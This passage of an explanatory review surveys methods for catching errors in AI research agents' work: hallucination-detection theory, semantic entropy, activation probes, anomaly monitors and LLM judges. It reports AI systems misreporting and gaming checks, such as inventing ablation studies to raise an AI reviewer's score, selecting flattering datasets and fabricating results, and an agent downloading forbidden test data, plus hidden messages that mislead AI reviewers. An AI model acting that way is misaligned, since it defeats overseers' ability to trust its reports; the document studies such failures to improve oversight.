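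Schneider mentions another option, a stricter rule that guarantees the policy indirectly. A bank could, for example, forbid the agent to open the field that contains the applicant's name. This is a rule about individual runs, and if nothing else in the file hints at the name, the name can't affect the decision. But an email address may reveal the name, and the rule also stops an agent that needs the name only to address a letter.

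The distinction between one run and many also helps explain why rules catch biased code more easily than a biased rejection note. Code describes how a program will treat every applicant, so a single trace that contains the code provides information about many future runs, while the note describes only one decision.

### A correct result with a wrong explanation

An agent can also measure something correctly but misunderstand what the measurement means. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) gave coding agents a simulation of a light detector embedded in ice. When a muon or an electron passes nearby, the detector records a burst of photons. The agents had to find out whether the photons' arrival times could distinguish the two particles.

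One way to tell muons from electrons is to measure the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first one. The share is higher for muons because a muon travels in a straight line, and light from one short stretch of its path reaches the detector as a sharp front. An electron produces a shower of particles whose light arrives over about ten nanoseconds.

Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the task 20 times, with varying amounts of guidance, and two Gemini 2.5 models four times each. In 4 of the 20 Claude runs and 3 of the 8 Gemini runs, the agent's result held up on the data it presented, but its explanation contradicted its own data or was broader than the data supported. Eulig calls this pattern "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism".

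Three of the Claude agents measured the share of photons arriving in the first 20–25% of each event's total duration. At 10 metres, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The difference is real, but the agents wrongly concluded from it that light from electrons arrives in a sharper front. Using the same events, Eulig recomputed the share arriving within one nanosecond and got 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons, so light from muons has the sharper front.

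The difference in photon counts had misled the agents. An electron event typically had 114 photons and a muon event 14. An electron event has so many photons that a few arrive very late, which stretches its total duration and leaves most of the others within its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles leave about four photons, the share arriving in the first quarter was 0.51 for both.

The 0.92 is correct and comes from the right data, but the reason the agents gave for it is wrong. Tracing the reported number to its experiment wouldn't expose this mistake.

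Another Claude agent's instructions included a false hint that electrons have the higher share of early photons. The agent tested the hint and rejected it. But it then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and defended it by claiming that muon light spreads over 10–15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

These errors are easier to detect than the swapped plot labels, because the agents' own files contained the contradicting data. Eulig proposes a check that derives a prediction from the agent's explanation, such as which particle should show the larger spread, and tests it at a distance the agent hadn't used as evidence. The check exposed the errors in four of the seven cases. For the other three, Eulig had to recompute the measure already known to work, which wouldn't be possible in a new field.

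The check ends with a simple comparison that a rule could make, but a person or a model must first work out what the explanation predicts. This requires knowledge of physics and has to be done again for every claim. A wrong explanation can also pass if its prediction happens to be right at the distance tested.

Eulig designed both checks after identifying the seven cases, so catching all seven doesn't give a detection rate. The study used one simulation and models that have since been superseded, and Eulig alone classified the runs, so the study shows that the failure occurs but not how often. All five agents given the correct measure computed it properly, but none of the five given an open-ended task adopted it.

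### Learning from correct examples alone

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that no detector can work in general by learning what correct output looks like and flagging whatever doesn't fit. This method might otherwise have helped if people can't write a rule for every error, since it needs no predefined patterns.

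They describe detection as a game. The game has a list of possible statements and a collection of candidate sets L₁, L₂, and so on. Each candidate contains the statements that would be true if the world were a certain way. An adversary secretly picks one candidate, K, as the truth, and picks G, the set of statements that a language model produces. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

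The adversary then presents true statements one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but every statement in K must eventually appear. After each one, the detector may make a finite number of queries, each checking whether a particular statement belongs to a particular candidate or to G. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates and gets no feedback on the guess. The detector succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on, however late.

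Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can always succeed if and only if it is possible to identify K from the same examples. E. Mark Gold introduced that problem, called language identification, in 1967.

One half of the proof is straightforward. A detector that has identified K can go through the list of statements, looking for one that is in G but not in K. If such a statement exists, the detector will eventually find it.

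For the other half, suppose a successful detector exists and the task is to find K from an ordered list of candidates. The first test discards any candidate that lacks a statement the adversary has read out. This eventually removes every candidate that is missing part of K, but it never removes one that contains all of K plus some false statements, because that candidate includes every true example. The second test therefore runs the detector on each remaining candidate as though it were a model's output. The detector eventually flags the candidates that contain false statements, and the first candidate on the list to pass both tests is then K.

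### Gold's example

Language identification is impossible for most collections, including a simple one that Gold studied. If we number the possible statements 1, 2, 3 and so on, the candidates for the truth in this collection are all the finite sets of numbers, plus the infinite set of all numbers. If the model asserts every statement, so that G is the infinite set, it hallucinates if the truth is a finite set but not if the truth is the infinite set.

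The adversary begins by repeating 1. If the truth is {1}, the model hallucinates, so the detector must eventually report a hallucination. Once it does, the adversary switches to repeating 2. The examples now fit {1, 2}, and the model would still be hallucinating if that were the truth, so the detector must eventually report one again. The adversary then moves on to 3.

The adversary can make any detector fail. If the detector at some stage never again flags the model as hallucinating, the adversary stays at that stage. The truth is then a finite set, the model is hallucinating, and the detector is wrong from then on. Otherwise, the adversary goes on to list every number. The truth is then the infinite set and the model never hallucinated, but the detector has flagged it infinitely many times.

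Dana Angluin found the general condition in 1980. Every candidate must have a "tell-tale", a finite sample of its statements. Any smaller candidate contained in the first must lack at least one statement in that sample. The infinite set in Gold's example has no tell-tale, because every finite sample of it is itself a candidate.

Some infinite collections do meet the condition. If each candidate consists of the multiples of one whole number, the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals that number. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly cite this collection as one where detection is impossible.

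### What labelled errors add

The result changes if the adversary must present every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector then reports a hallucination as soon as it sees a statement in G labelled false, which eventually happens if and only if the model hallucinates. In Gold's example, if the truth is {1, 2}, the label "false" on 3 is enough to reveal a hallucination. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection.

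A library of correct reports therefore isn't enough to identify false claims. A claim may be missing from it because the claim is false, or because it is a new scientific finding that nobody has written down yet. A detector also needs examples of mistakes, or some assumption that narrows the candidates. Neither has to be a predefined pattern. An expert can recognise that a statement is wrong without being able to describe the kind of error, and Karbasi and colleagues take their result as support for training on expert feedback.

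Their positive result is limited, however, because the detector in the proof only looks statements up in a growing list. It exposes a hallucinating model only when someone labels one of that model's own false statements. Catching new errors would require generalising from the labelled ones, which the proof doesn't address. Bowen Xu argues that a trained detector will also misjudge some unfamiliar cases, so the problem moves from the model to its detector.

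### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result that rules out any detector that succeeds for every candidate truth, every model and every order of examples. Karbasi and colleagues say it also holds when the examples arrive at random, so it doesn't depend on an adversary choosing their order. But a detector that fails in some possible worlds could still do well in the actual one, and an operator cares more about this month's reports than about behavior in the limit.

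The detector in the game must also decide whether a model ever hallucinates, while most monitors judge one output at a time. Correct examples are enough, in the limit, to judge a single statement. The detector can call the statement false until it appears among the examples, and this verdict is eventually right whether or not the statement is true. Such a monitor would be useless in practice, because it would flag every true statement it hadn't yet seen and nobody could say how long to wait. But the impossibility that Karbasi and colleagues prove does not apply to single outputs.

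The detector in the theorem also cannot look up whether a statement belongs to K, but a monitor with access to a catalogue or a laboratory can check some statements directly. Each time a reliable source shows that a claim is false, the monitor gains a labelled error.

Finally, a monitor can be useful without catching everything. Karbasi and colleagues suggest a more modest goal for future work, which is to detect whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold. Xin Xu gives a limit for partial detection from a single trace:

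balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV(P₀, P₁).

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty runs the monitor flags and the share of sound runs it passes. P₀ and P₁ are the probability distributions of traces from sound and faulty runs, respectively. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ assign to the same set of traces.

Suppose 60% of faulty reports and 20% of sound ones contain hedged wording, and no other feature of the traces separates the two groups better. TV is then 0.4, and the best possible balanced accuracy is 70%. A monitor that flags hedged wording reaches this limit by catching 60% of the faulty reports and passing 80% of the sound ones. If sound and faulty runs leave traces with the same distribution, as may be the case for the fungicide reports, the limit is 50%, which is no better than guessing.

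For most content failures, nobody knows how large this distance is. It depends on whether a model leaves different traces when it is wrong, for instance by giving a different answer each time someone repeats the question.

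## The case for reading the model's own uncertainty and the shape of the run

If a model behaves differently when it is wrong, a monitor can look for that difference even if nobody has described the error in advance. Suppose the agricultural institute asks an agent ten times what causes a leaf disease, and the agent names a fungus four times, a virus three times and a bacterium three times. If the disease has a single cause, at least six of the ten answers are wrong, and working that out requires no knowledge of plant pathology.

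Repeating a run could also expose invented data. An agent that reads a real file gets the same average temperature every time, but the agent in SciIntegrity-Bench that made up its sensor readings would probably have reported a different one on a second run, unless its code fixed the random seed.

Researchers have looked for similar signs of error in the numbers a model computes internally and in how an agent's run unfolds. In principle, all these signals can catch mistakes nobody anticipated, which is their main advantage over rules.

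### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Nature, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turned disagreement between a model's answers into a score. They call an answer a confabulation if it is wrong and changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

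The method begins by sampling several answers to the same question, ten in their main tests. A language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France. Finally, a program computes the entropy over the groups:

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is a group's share of the probability. The full version of the method adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in each group. A simpler version uses the share of answers in the group, so it needs nothing but the text, and it works about as well.

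If all ten answers mean the same thing, there is one group with p = 1. Since log 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. If they split 4/3/3, as in the leaf disease example, then with natural logarithms

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09.

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30. An operator picks a threshold and treats any answer with higher entropy as suspect.

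Without the grouping step, ten wordings of one correct answer would look like disagreement. But the grouping can go wrong. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the program put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Longer texts need more preparation, so for biographies Farquhar and colleagues had a program split the text into single claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions.

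The tests of semantic entropy covered six models and five sets of questions. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. A classifier trained on labelled answers averaged 0.687, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different set than the training questions.

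The test conditions suited the method. Farquhar and colleagues left out the background passages that come with some of the question sets, because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study. An agent that searches the web or opens files usually has such passages, so its errors may come more often from misreading a source, or from a bad source, than from a lack of knowledge.

### Results on newer models

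Semantic entropy still works well on short factual questions. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.91 on trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, but 0.72 on long factual answers from the same model. Semantic entropy also scored lower on the larger Llama-3.3-70B in all four of the paper's tests, including 0.81 on trivia. This could mean that stronger models make fewer arbitrary errors, but two models are too few to tell, and Farquhar and colleagues found stable scores across models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

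*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, is less favourable. It ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four open models under the same conditions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering and 0.51 to 0.62 on mathematics. On the tool-call test, the closest in the collection to agent work, it scored 0.60 and 0.63 on the two models with results.

These scores come from only five samples per question, so the entropy is coarse. Sorting the samples into groups may also hurt the scores. Another resampling method, which measures how similar the sampled texts are without grouping them, scored 0.67 to 0.79 on the same tool calls. The model's stated confidence scored only 0.50 to 0.69.

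In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used resampling for a slightly different purpose, to predict which mathematics problems a small model, Qwen3-4B, could solve. They scored the predictions by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to solvable and unsolvable problems. Semantic entropy over five answers scored 0.75, and the rate of agreement among the five answers scored 0.78. The probability of the least likely token (a word or part of a word) in a single answer did about as well, at 0.76. After training to predict its own success, the model scored 0.80 without first writing out any solutions.

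Resampling costs more for agents than for chatbots, because ten samples require ten full runs instead of ten short answers. An operator could save money by resampling only the final report from the same files. That might expose the misreported 94.1%, if the agent wrote the correct 81.3% in most of the other versions. It wouldn't expose the swapped labels in the fungicide trial, because every version would start from the same spreadsheet. No amount of resampling will expose a confident error, because the model repeats it each time.

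### The same questions every day

Chatbots in ordinary use sometimes change their answers enough that repeating a question reveals mistakes. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports on ten weeks in which its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day. They graded the answers by hand on five criteria, including whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and across different wordings.

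According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, the benchmark tested the chatbots Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several answered 2022 on some days and 2025 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On 4 August Gemini said 12,210 migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of the year. It had subtracted only July's arrivals from a total that ran to 1 August, so its figure wrongly included arrivals on 1 August. The chatbots' wrong answers sounded as confident as their right ones.

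A monitor that asked the football question several times would have had a good chance of detecting a problem. But Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, and many of the other errors probably didn't vary much between answers. For example, several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. If a chatbot makes this mistake every time, its answers are consistent, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the error.

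Change over time is also a less specific signal than semantic entropy. Ten samples taken within a minute differ only because of the model's randomness, but answers from different days can also differ because a company has updated its chatbot or the facts have changed. A chatbot should change its answer when the facts change, so a consistent answer can be wrong. On 15 September, for example, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

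### Probes that read a model's activations

Resampling uses only the model's outputs, but an operator who has the model's files can also examine its internal computations. At every layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from these numbers whether the text is wrong. It adds almost no computation, because the model produces the activations anyway.

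Obeso and colleagues built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. The probe's estimate for token i is

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b),

where hᵢ is the list of activations at a layer near the end of the model, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A name or date gets the highest score of any token in it, since often only part of it is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last two digits.

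The training examples came from long, detailed answers that models wrote on subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked each name, date or citation as supported or not. Nobody had to describe what invented names have in common, but the method needs thousands of labelled errors. This fits the result by Karbasi and colleagues that detection is possible with labelled errors but not with correct examples alone.

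The table gives AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B. The larger probe also trains small added components, called adapters, inside the model.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Long medical answers (not in training) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Mathematics (not in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

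The results on mathematics are surprising because the probes were trained only on names, dates and similar items, and these results suggest that the activations carry some general sign of error. Probes also worked on text from other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04. But probes trained only on short answers trailed by about 0.10 on long ones.

Even the best probe is not ready for unsupervised use. When it was set to flag 10% of the supported items in long factual answers, it caught 72% of the invented ones. When Obeso and colleagues used probes to make models abstain from risky answers, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

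The training labels contain mistakes too. In a test with 904 planted errors, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. It also counted an item as invented if the search found too little information, so a probe may learn to flag obscure facts along with false ones. That would be a serious weakness in research, because little has been written about new results.

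Obeso and colleagues also point out that many false statements, like the one about 94.1%, connect real things incorrectly but contain nothing invented. *Real-Time Detection* targets such errors only indirectly, through whatever general sign of error the probe picks up. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network to capture more complicated patterns, but it also works token by token.

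### How well probes carry over

Li and colleagues' comparison also supports using probes. SAPLMA, a 2023 probe trained on labelled answers, scored 0.86 to 0.93 on tool calls, 0.70 to 0.79 on science problems that require a theorem, and only 0.60 to 0.73 on code. Its training and test examples came from the same dataset each time, so these scores don't show how well it would work on a new kind of task.

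*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) argues that much of the apparent progress in this field comes from flawed tests. Four of the six test sets it examines put the answer text into the prompt, so a detector can learn differences in wording instead of signs of error. On one of these, HaluEval, a program that only compares the wording of answers scored 0.98. The paper's own probe scored 0.96 there but fell to 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers.

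On HaluBench, a test set without this flaw, the paper's probe and SAPLMA both reached 0.91 on Llama-3.3-70B. The wording comparison still scored 0.77, so the probes' advantage may be smaller than it looks. In a separate transfer test, a probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on new examples from the same set and between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five test sets.

The two studies report conflicting results on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents. SAPLMA scored 0.46 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test, slightly worse than guessing, but 0.70 to 0.78 in Li and colleagues'. One difference is that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 responses graded by human experts, while Li and colleagues had their models write new responses and GPT-4o-mini grade them. A probe could learn to predict what GPT-4o-mini would call an error but be worse at predicting what an expert would.

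*PARALLAX* also reports inconsistent results for RAGTruth. Its text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods, but its main table lists 0.78 for a method that measures how much the activations vary across ten answers. The same method scored 0.27, far below chance, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, because activations varied less for the myths than for the truth.

### Monitors trained on healthy agent runs

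A third approach looks for agent runs that take an unusual course, without checking whether individual statements are true. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) trains its monitors only on healthy runs, so nobody has to supply examples of failure. The monitors don't need the model's activations, so they can be used with commercial models.

The basic version records 43 numbers at each step. Of these, 32 summarise the text, four describe how uncertain the model was about its tokens, and the rest describe the action, including its type, its duration and whether it caused an error. A small network trained on healthy runs predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. The monitor then measures how far the actual numbers are from the prediction, relative to the usual prediction error.

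One odd step shouldn't trigger an alarm, so the monitor keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ),

where zₜ is the standardised surprise at step t and κ is a small allowance subtracted each time. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 4. During a normal run z stays around 0, so S stays at 0. If the agent starts to go wrong and z rises to 1.5, S grows by 1 per step and the alarm sounds at the fifth. The monitor keeps separate totals for text, uncertainty and actions, and uses the highest. Dubey sets the threshold using other healthy runs, so that a chosen share of them, such as 5%, would set it off.

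Dubey's collection contains 2,823 runs from 25 datasets, with agents built on two small open model families and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper is inconsistent about how many were live runs with real tools, giving the number as all 2,823 in one place and 770 in another. Software inserted most of the failures, so the step where each of those began is known.

The monitor caught between 48% and 100% of agents stuck in loops, depending on the dataset, and at least 66% of abrupt changes of goal on four of the five datasets. Scoring a step took about 200 microseconds. But the running total needs time to build up. On an outside collection of agent failures, the monitor caught 51% of those with at least nine steps left to run and none of those with three or fewer, which made up most of the collection.

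### Why corrupted content got through

The same monitors did badly when a tool returned wrong or garbled content, catching only 28% of these cases across the pooled datasets. On any single dataset, they caught at most 20% of the runs in which the agent received the wrong document. An agent that receives the wrong document usually reads it, calls the next tool and writes an answer of ordinary length, so nothing about its behaviour is unusual.

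Dubey raised the rate to 59% by adding nine measures of the content itself, including how much a tool's result differs from the query, whether the data is properly formatted, whether it contains strange characters, and whether it shares any relevant words with the request. (The paper's table of results has 27% and 58%.) Detection of behavioural failures also rose, from 74% to 79%.

This improvement is weaker support for anomaly detection than it seems. Somebody had to notice which failures were getting through and design measurements to reveal them, which is also how people write rules. The new measurements also help only if the corruption is visible. If a trial database returns a yield of 5.1 tonnes instead of 6.2, the result is wrong but still relevant and well formatted. Dubey states that no monitor of this type can detect such a value without an outside reference.

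In tests on other failures, monitoring again detected bad actions more often than bad content. In a second outside collection, the monitor caught 51% of runs in which an agent used excessive privileges, but only 3.8% of those with inaccurate information. Dubey also collected 30 runs without planted failures, using a setting that makes the model's output more random, and 11 of them failed. Three of the failed runs contained fabricated counts, and the monitors caught one of these. They ranked the failed runs no higher than the healthy ones, and even after recalibration they flagged 36% of healthy runs.

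The theorem by Karbasi and colleagues doesn't rule out these monitors, because they are meant to learn what a normal run looks like, not which statements are true. But a run that looks normal can still end in a false report. What is normal also depends on the set-up. When a monitor fitted to one model was moved to another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Its AUROC was 0.53 on the new model, and rose to 0.89 after refitting.

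Removing the four numbers that describe the model's own uncertainty left the AUROC unchanged on the datasets that had them. Rules did better than the monitor on arithmetic tasks with known requirements. A program that recalculated each total from the tool results caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. The program caught 96% when it also checked that the agent had made every call the task required.

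### Whether any of these signals reveals bias

Resampling measures uncertainty, daily repetition measures instability, and monitors trained on healthy runs detect unusual behavior. A biased agent may show none of these. For example, if the hospital's screening agent always rejects a CV under a certain name, the entropy of those decisions is 0, so resampling would show no uncertainty.

Entropy can miss bias even when the decisions vary. Suppose the hospital submits the same CV ten times under each of two names, and the agent advances it nine times under name A and once under name B. In both cases

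H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33.

The two scores are identical, although the agent treats the names very differently, because the formula ignores which decision the agent favours for each name. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not detect systematically bad outputs, and a consistent preference for one name is systematic.

A monitor trained on supposedly healthy runs learns that a bias is normal if the agent already had that bias when its operator collected the runs. The monitor could also introduce a bias of its own. Applicants with unusual CVs, perhaps because they trained abroad, might set off more alarms for that reason alone.

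Probes are the most promising of these methods for bias, because they can learn from any examples people can label. The closest evidence concerns sycophancy, which, like bias, is a shift caused by something in the input. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on five types of true and false statements. A probe trained on any one type also worked on the other four but did poorly on sycophantic lies. Training on all the types of dishonesty together fixed this. A probe for unfair hiring decisions would therefore probably need examples of them, and someone would first have to establish which decisions were unfair.

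Resampling may still help auditors decide where to look. If an agent advances a CV in five runs out of ten, the decision is borderline, and a small influence such as the applicant's name is more likely to change it. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest rephrasing the question or using counterfactual scenarios, as well as varying the random seed. Changing only the applicant's name would make this a paired test, which can reveal bias whether or not the agent's decisions vary between runs.

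## The case for a second model that reads the work

Uncertainty scores and probes can suggest that an answer is wrong, but they don't identify the error. A scientist reviewing a colleague's analysis can identify errors without a list of what to look for. She checks each step against what she knows about the subject and objects if a conclusion doesn't follow. A second language model might be able to review an agent's work the same way.

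Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, describe a mistake that few people would have thought to write a rule for. Their system takes a published paper and its code and tries to improve the paper's method. One of the papers was about recognising pictures that belong to none of the categories a model knows. The standard test program in this field processes pictures in batches, each containing only familiar pictures or only unfamiliar ones. The agent adjusted each picture's score using statistics from its batch. Those statistics depended on the kind of batch, so they carried information about the right answer, and the measured improvement was false.

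The same adjustment can be harmless when batches are mixed, so a rule against it would also flag sound code. A reader has to understand how this test works to see the error. Miyai and colleagues write that human experts recognise it immediately, and a model that knew the field well enough might too.

Model readers have already found errors of this sort. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system whose users can question "audit agents", separate agents that read the system's records. In a genetics project, an audit revealed that the research agent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so every gene starting with "CD" counted as related. In a project on proteins, an audit agent traced some stored predictions to test data that the research agent had downloaded despite instructions not to. The team went back to the last clean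 checkpoint and repeated the later work with tighter restrictions. These are individual successes, and nobody knows how many similar errors the audits missed.

### Setting up an LLM judge

The prompt for an LLM judge contains instructions, the material to assess and a format for the verdict. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) built a judge to look for flaws in research by AI agents. Its prompt contained the finished paper, the code, the logs, a description of the research task, and guidance on recognising one flaw. The judge answered yes or no and explained its answer.

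Other judges return a score. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) had a model rate each message between agents on five kinds of risk, each from 0 to 1. A program then flagged the message if the rating for prompt injection reached 0.70 or any other rating reached 0.50.

The instructions can be narrow or open. For the agricultural institute's report on leaf disease, an operator could ask a judge any of these:

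- Did the agent use photographs from the unseen farms to tune the program?
- Does the record support the claim of 94.1% accuracy on unseen farms?
- What is wrong with this analysis?

The first question is a checklist item. A judge with a checklist can recognise an unfamiliar instance of a familiar problem, as GitHub's threat detector does, but somebody must have thought of the problem first. The second question leaves the kind of error open but limits the judge to claims that appear in the report. Only the third lets the judge raise a problem that nobody has considered.

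The third is also the hardest to test. Researchers can calculate recall only if they know every error in the document, and if the judge reports an error that nobody planted, an expert has to decide whether it is real. Most available measurements therefore come from checklists or checks of individual claims.

### A paper with and without its logs

Luo and colleagues studied two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that plan experiments, run them and write papers about the results. They invented a task so that the underlying models couldn't have seen the answers in training. A program receives a row of coloured shapes and must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting it, such as "there are exactly three triangles and the fourth shape is red".

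They looked for four flaws: choosing test datasets that favour the method, letting test data influence training, reporting only the favourable measures, and running several versions and publishing only the one that happened to do best on the test data.

Some of these flaws occurred naturally. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest fifth of the datasets, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets listed. Both systems sometimes used a smaller or invented dataset without mentioning this in their papers, though neither trained on the test data. In some runs, Luo and colleagues randomly changed 20% or 30% of the labels, which should have limited accuracy to about 80% or 70%, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of those runs.

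To test for selective publication, they gave each system five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst, and had its automatic scoring function choose one. They then reversed the test results, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the change, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. If a paper presents only the chosen experiment, readers can't tell that the other four were run.

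Luo and colleagues then assembled 200 projects for each flaw, half with the flaw and half without, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Selective use of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
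| Selective publication of results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the full record, the judge flagged 78.3% of the flawed projects and 30.0% of the sound ones. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any paper an AI system has produced.

The poor result from papers alone comes partly from how the researchers built the test. Where a flaw was rare or absent in the systems' own work, they inserted it by hand. To create projects that trained on test data, for example, they changed the code and edited the logs to match. If the paper stayed the same, its text contained no evidence of the flaw, and a better judge would have done no better. The same limit applies to the two fungicide reports with identical traces, except that here the evidence existed in the code and logs and only had to be given to the judge.

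Current models would probably do better than 74%, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is old and relatively small. But each prompt described the flaw to look for, so the experiment doesn't measure whether a judge would notice a flaw that nobody had listed.

### Experiments invented to satisfy a reviewer

A judge that reads only the paper can also make an agent's work worse. While developing Jr. AI Scientist, Miyai and colleagues used an AI reviewer to give the writing agent feedback on its drafts. The reviewer commented that a paper needed more ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The agent often responded by describing studies it had never run, and the review score went up.

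The reviewer couldn't have noticed, because it had no access to the results. Miyai and colleagues point out that even if every ablation study in a paper were fabricated, a reviewer of the text couldn't tell. A human author would have to go through the result files to find out.

Telling the writing agent not to invent data or results wasn't enough by itself. Giving it a well-organised summary of the real results helped more, but the finished papers still described some experiments that hadn't taken place. These were in secondary analyses, where human reviewers might also overlook them.

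Hidden messages in a text can also mislead a judge. Luo and colleagues cite reports that human researchers have put them in papers to get better reviews from AI systems, often successfully, and warn that AI research systems could learn to manipulate reviewers too.

### Finding the evidence in a long record

Even with a complete record, a judge may not find the evidence it needs. Queen and colleagues tested this on three systems that had each built a program to classify variable stars (stars whose brightness changes). The systems were DiscoveryAgent, a commercial AI scientist called Kosmos, and a general coding agent that was repeatedly prompted to continue.

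The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 of them to make the work look better. Some alterations inflated a number or a sample size. Others removed a caveat, exaggerated an effect or described a validation step that hadn't happened. They repeated this with five different selections of claims per system. An auditor then received the claims and the system's records and labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Only "misrepresented" counted as a detection.

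Queen and colleagues report the results as F1 scores:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect auditor has an F1 of 1. Half of the 50 claims were false, so an auditor that called every claim misrepresented would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67.

When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol audited DiscoveryAgent's claims with access to the agent's records, its F1 was 0.965. Its F1 was lower for Kosmos and the coding agent, and Queen and colleagues got still lower scores for those two when they used GPT-5.6-Terra or GPT-5.6-Luna as the auditor. Without the records, GPT-5.6-Sol's F1 was only 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Flagging every claim would have scored higher in all three cases, which suggests that the auditor rarely called a claim misrepresented when it had nothing to check it against.

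The auditors missed some altered numbers even though the correct values were in the records. The report on Kosmos's work originally stated that 44.3% of the stars had data in one colour band, and the altered version said 58.7%. Only three of six auditors caught this, because the true value was in a separate file that the dataset summary pointed to. Queen and colleagues also lowered the rate at which the program confused two rare classes of star from 43% to 34%, and five of nine auditors noticed. The correct figure was in a notebook's output, not in the main results table.

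Auditors had similar trouble with the coding agent's records. The agent had warned in its report that it used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors failed to notice that this warning was gone, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Two of nine auditors missed inflated scores for rare classes because the summaries mixed results from different versions of the program.

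DiscoveryAgent saves a checkpoint after every request to a sub-agent, with a readable account of the request and result, and it keeps successive versions of the code. Queen and colleagues attribute the better audits to this structure. They designed DiscoveryAgent themselves. The altered claims weren't equally difficult for all three systems, but DiscoveryAgent's lead remained after they adjusted for difficulty. An operator can apply this lesson without changing the judge by having agents store each result next to the experiment that produced it.

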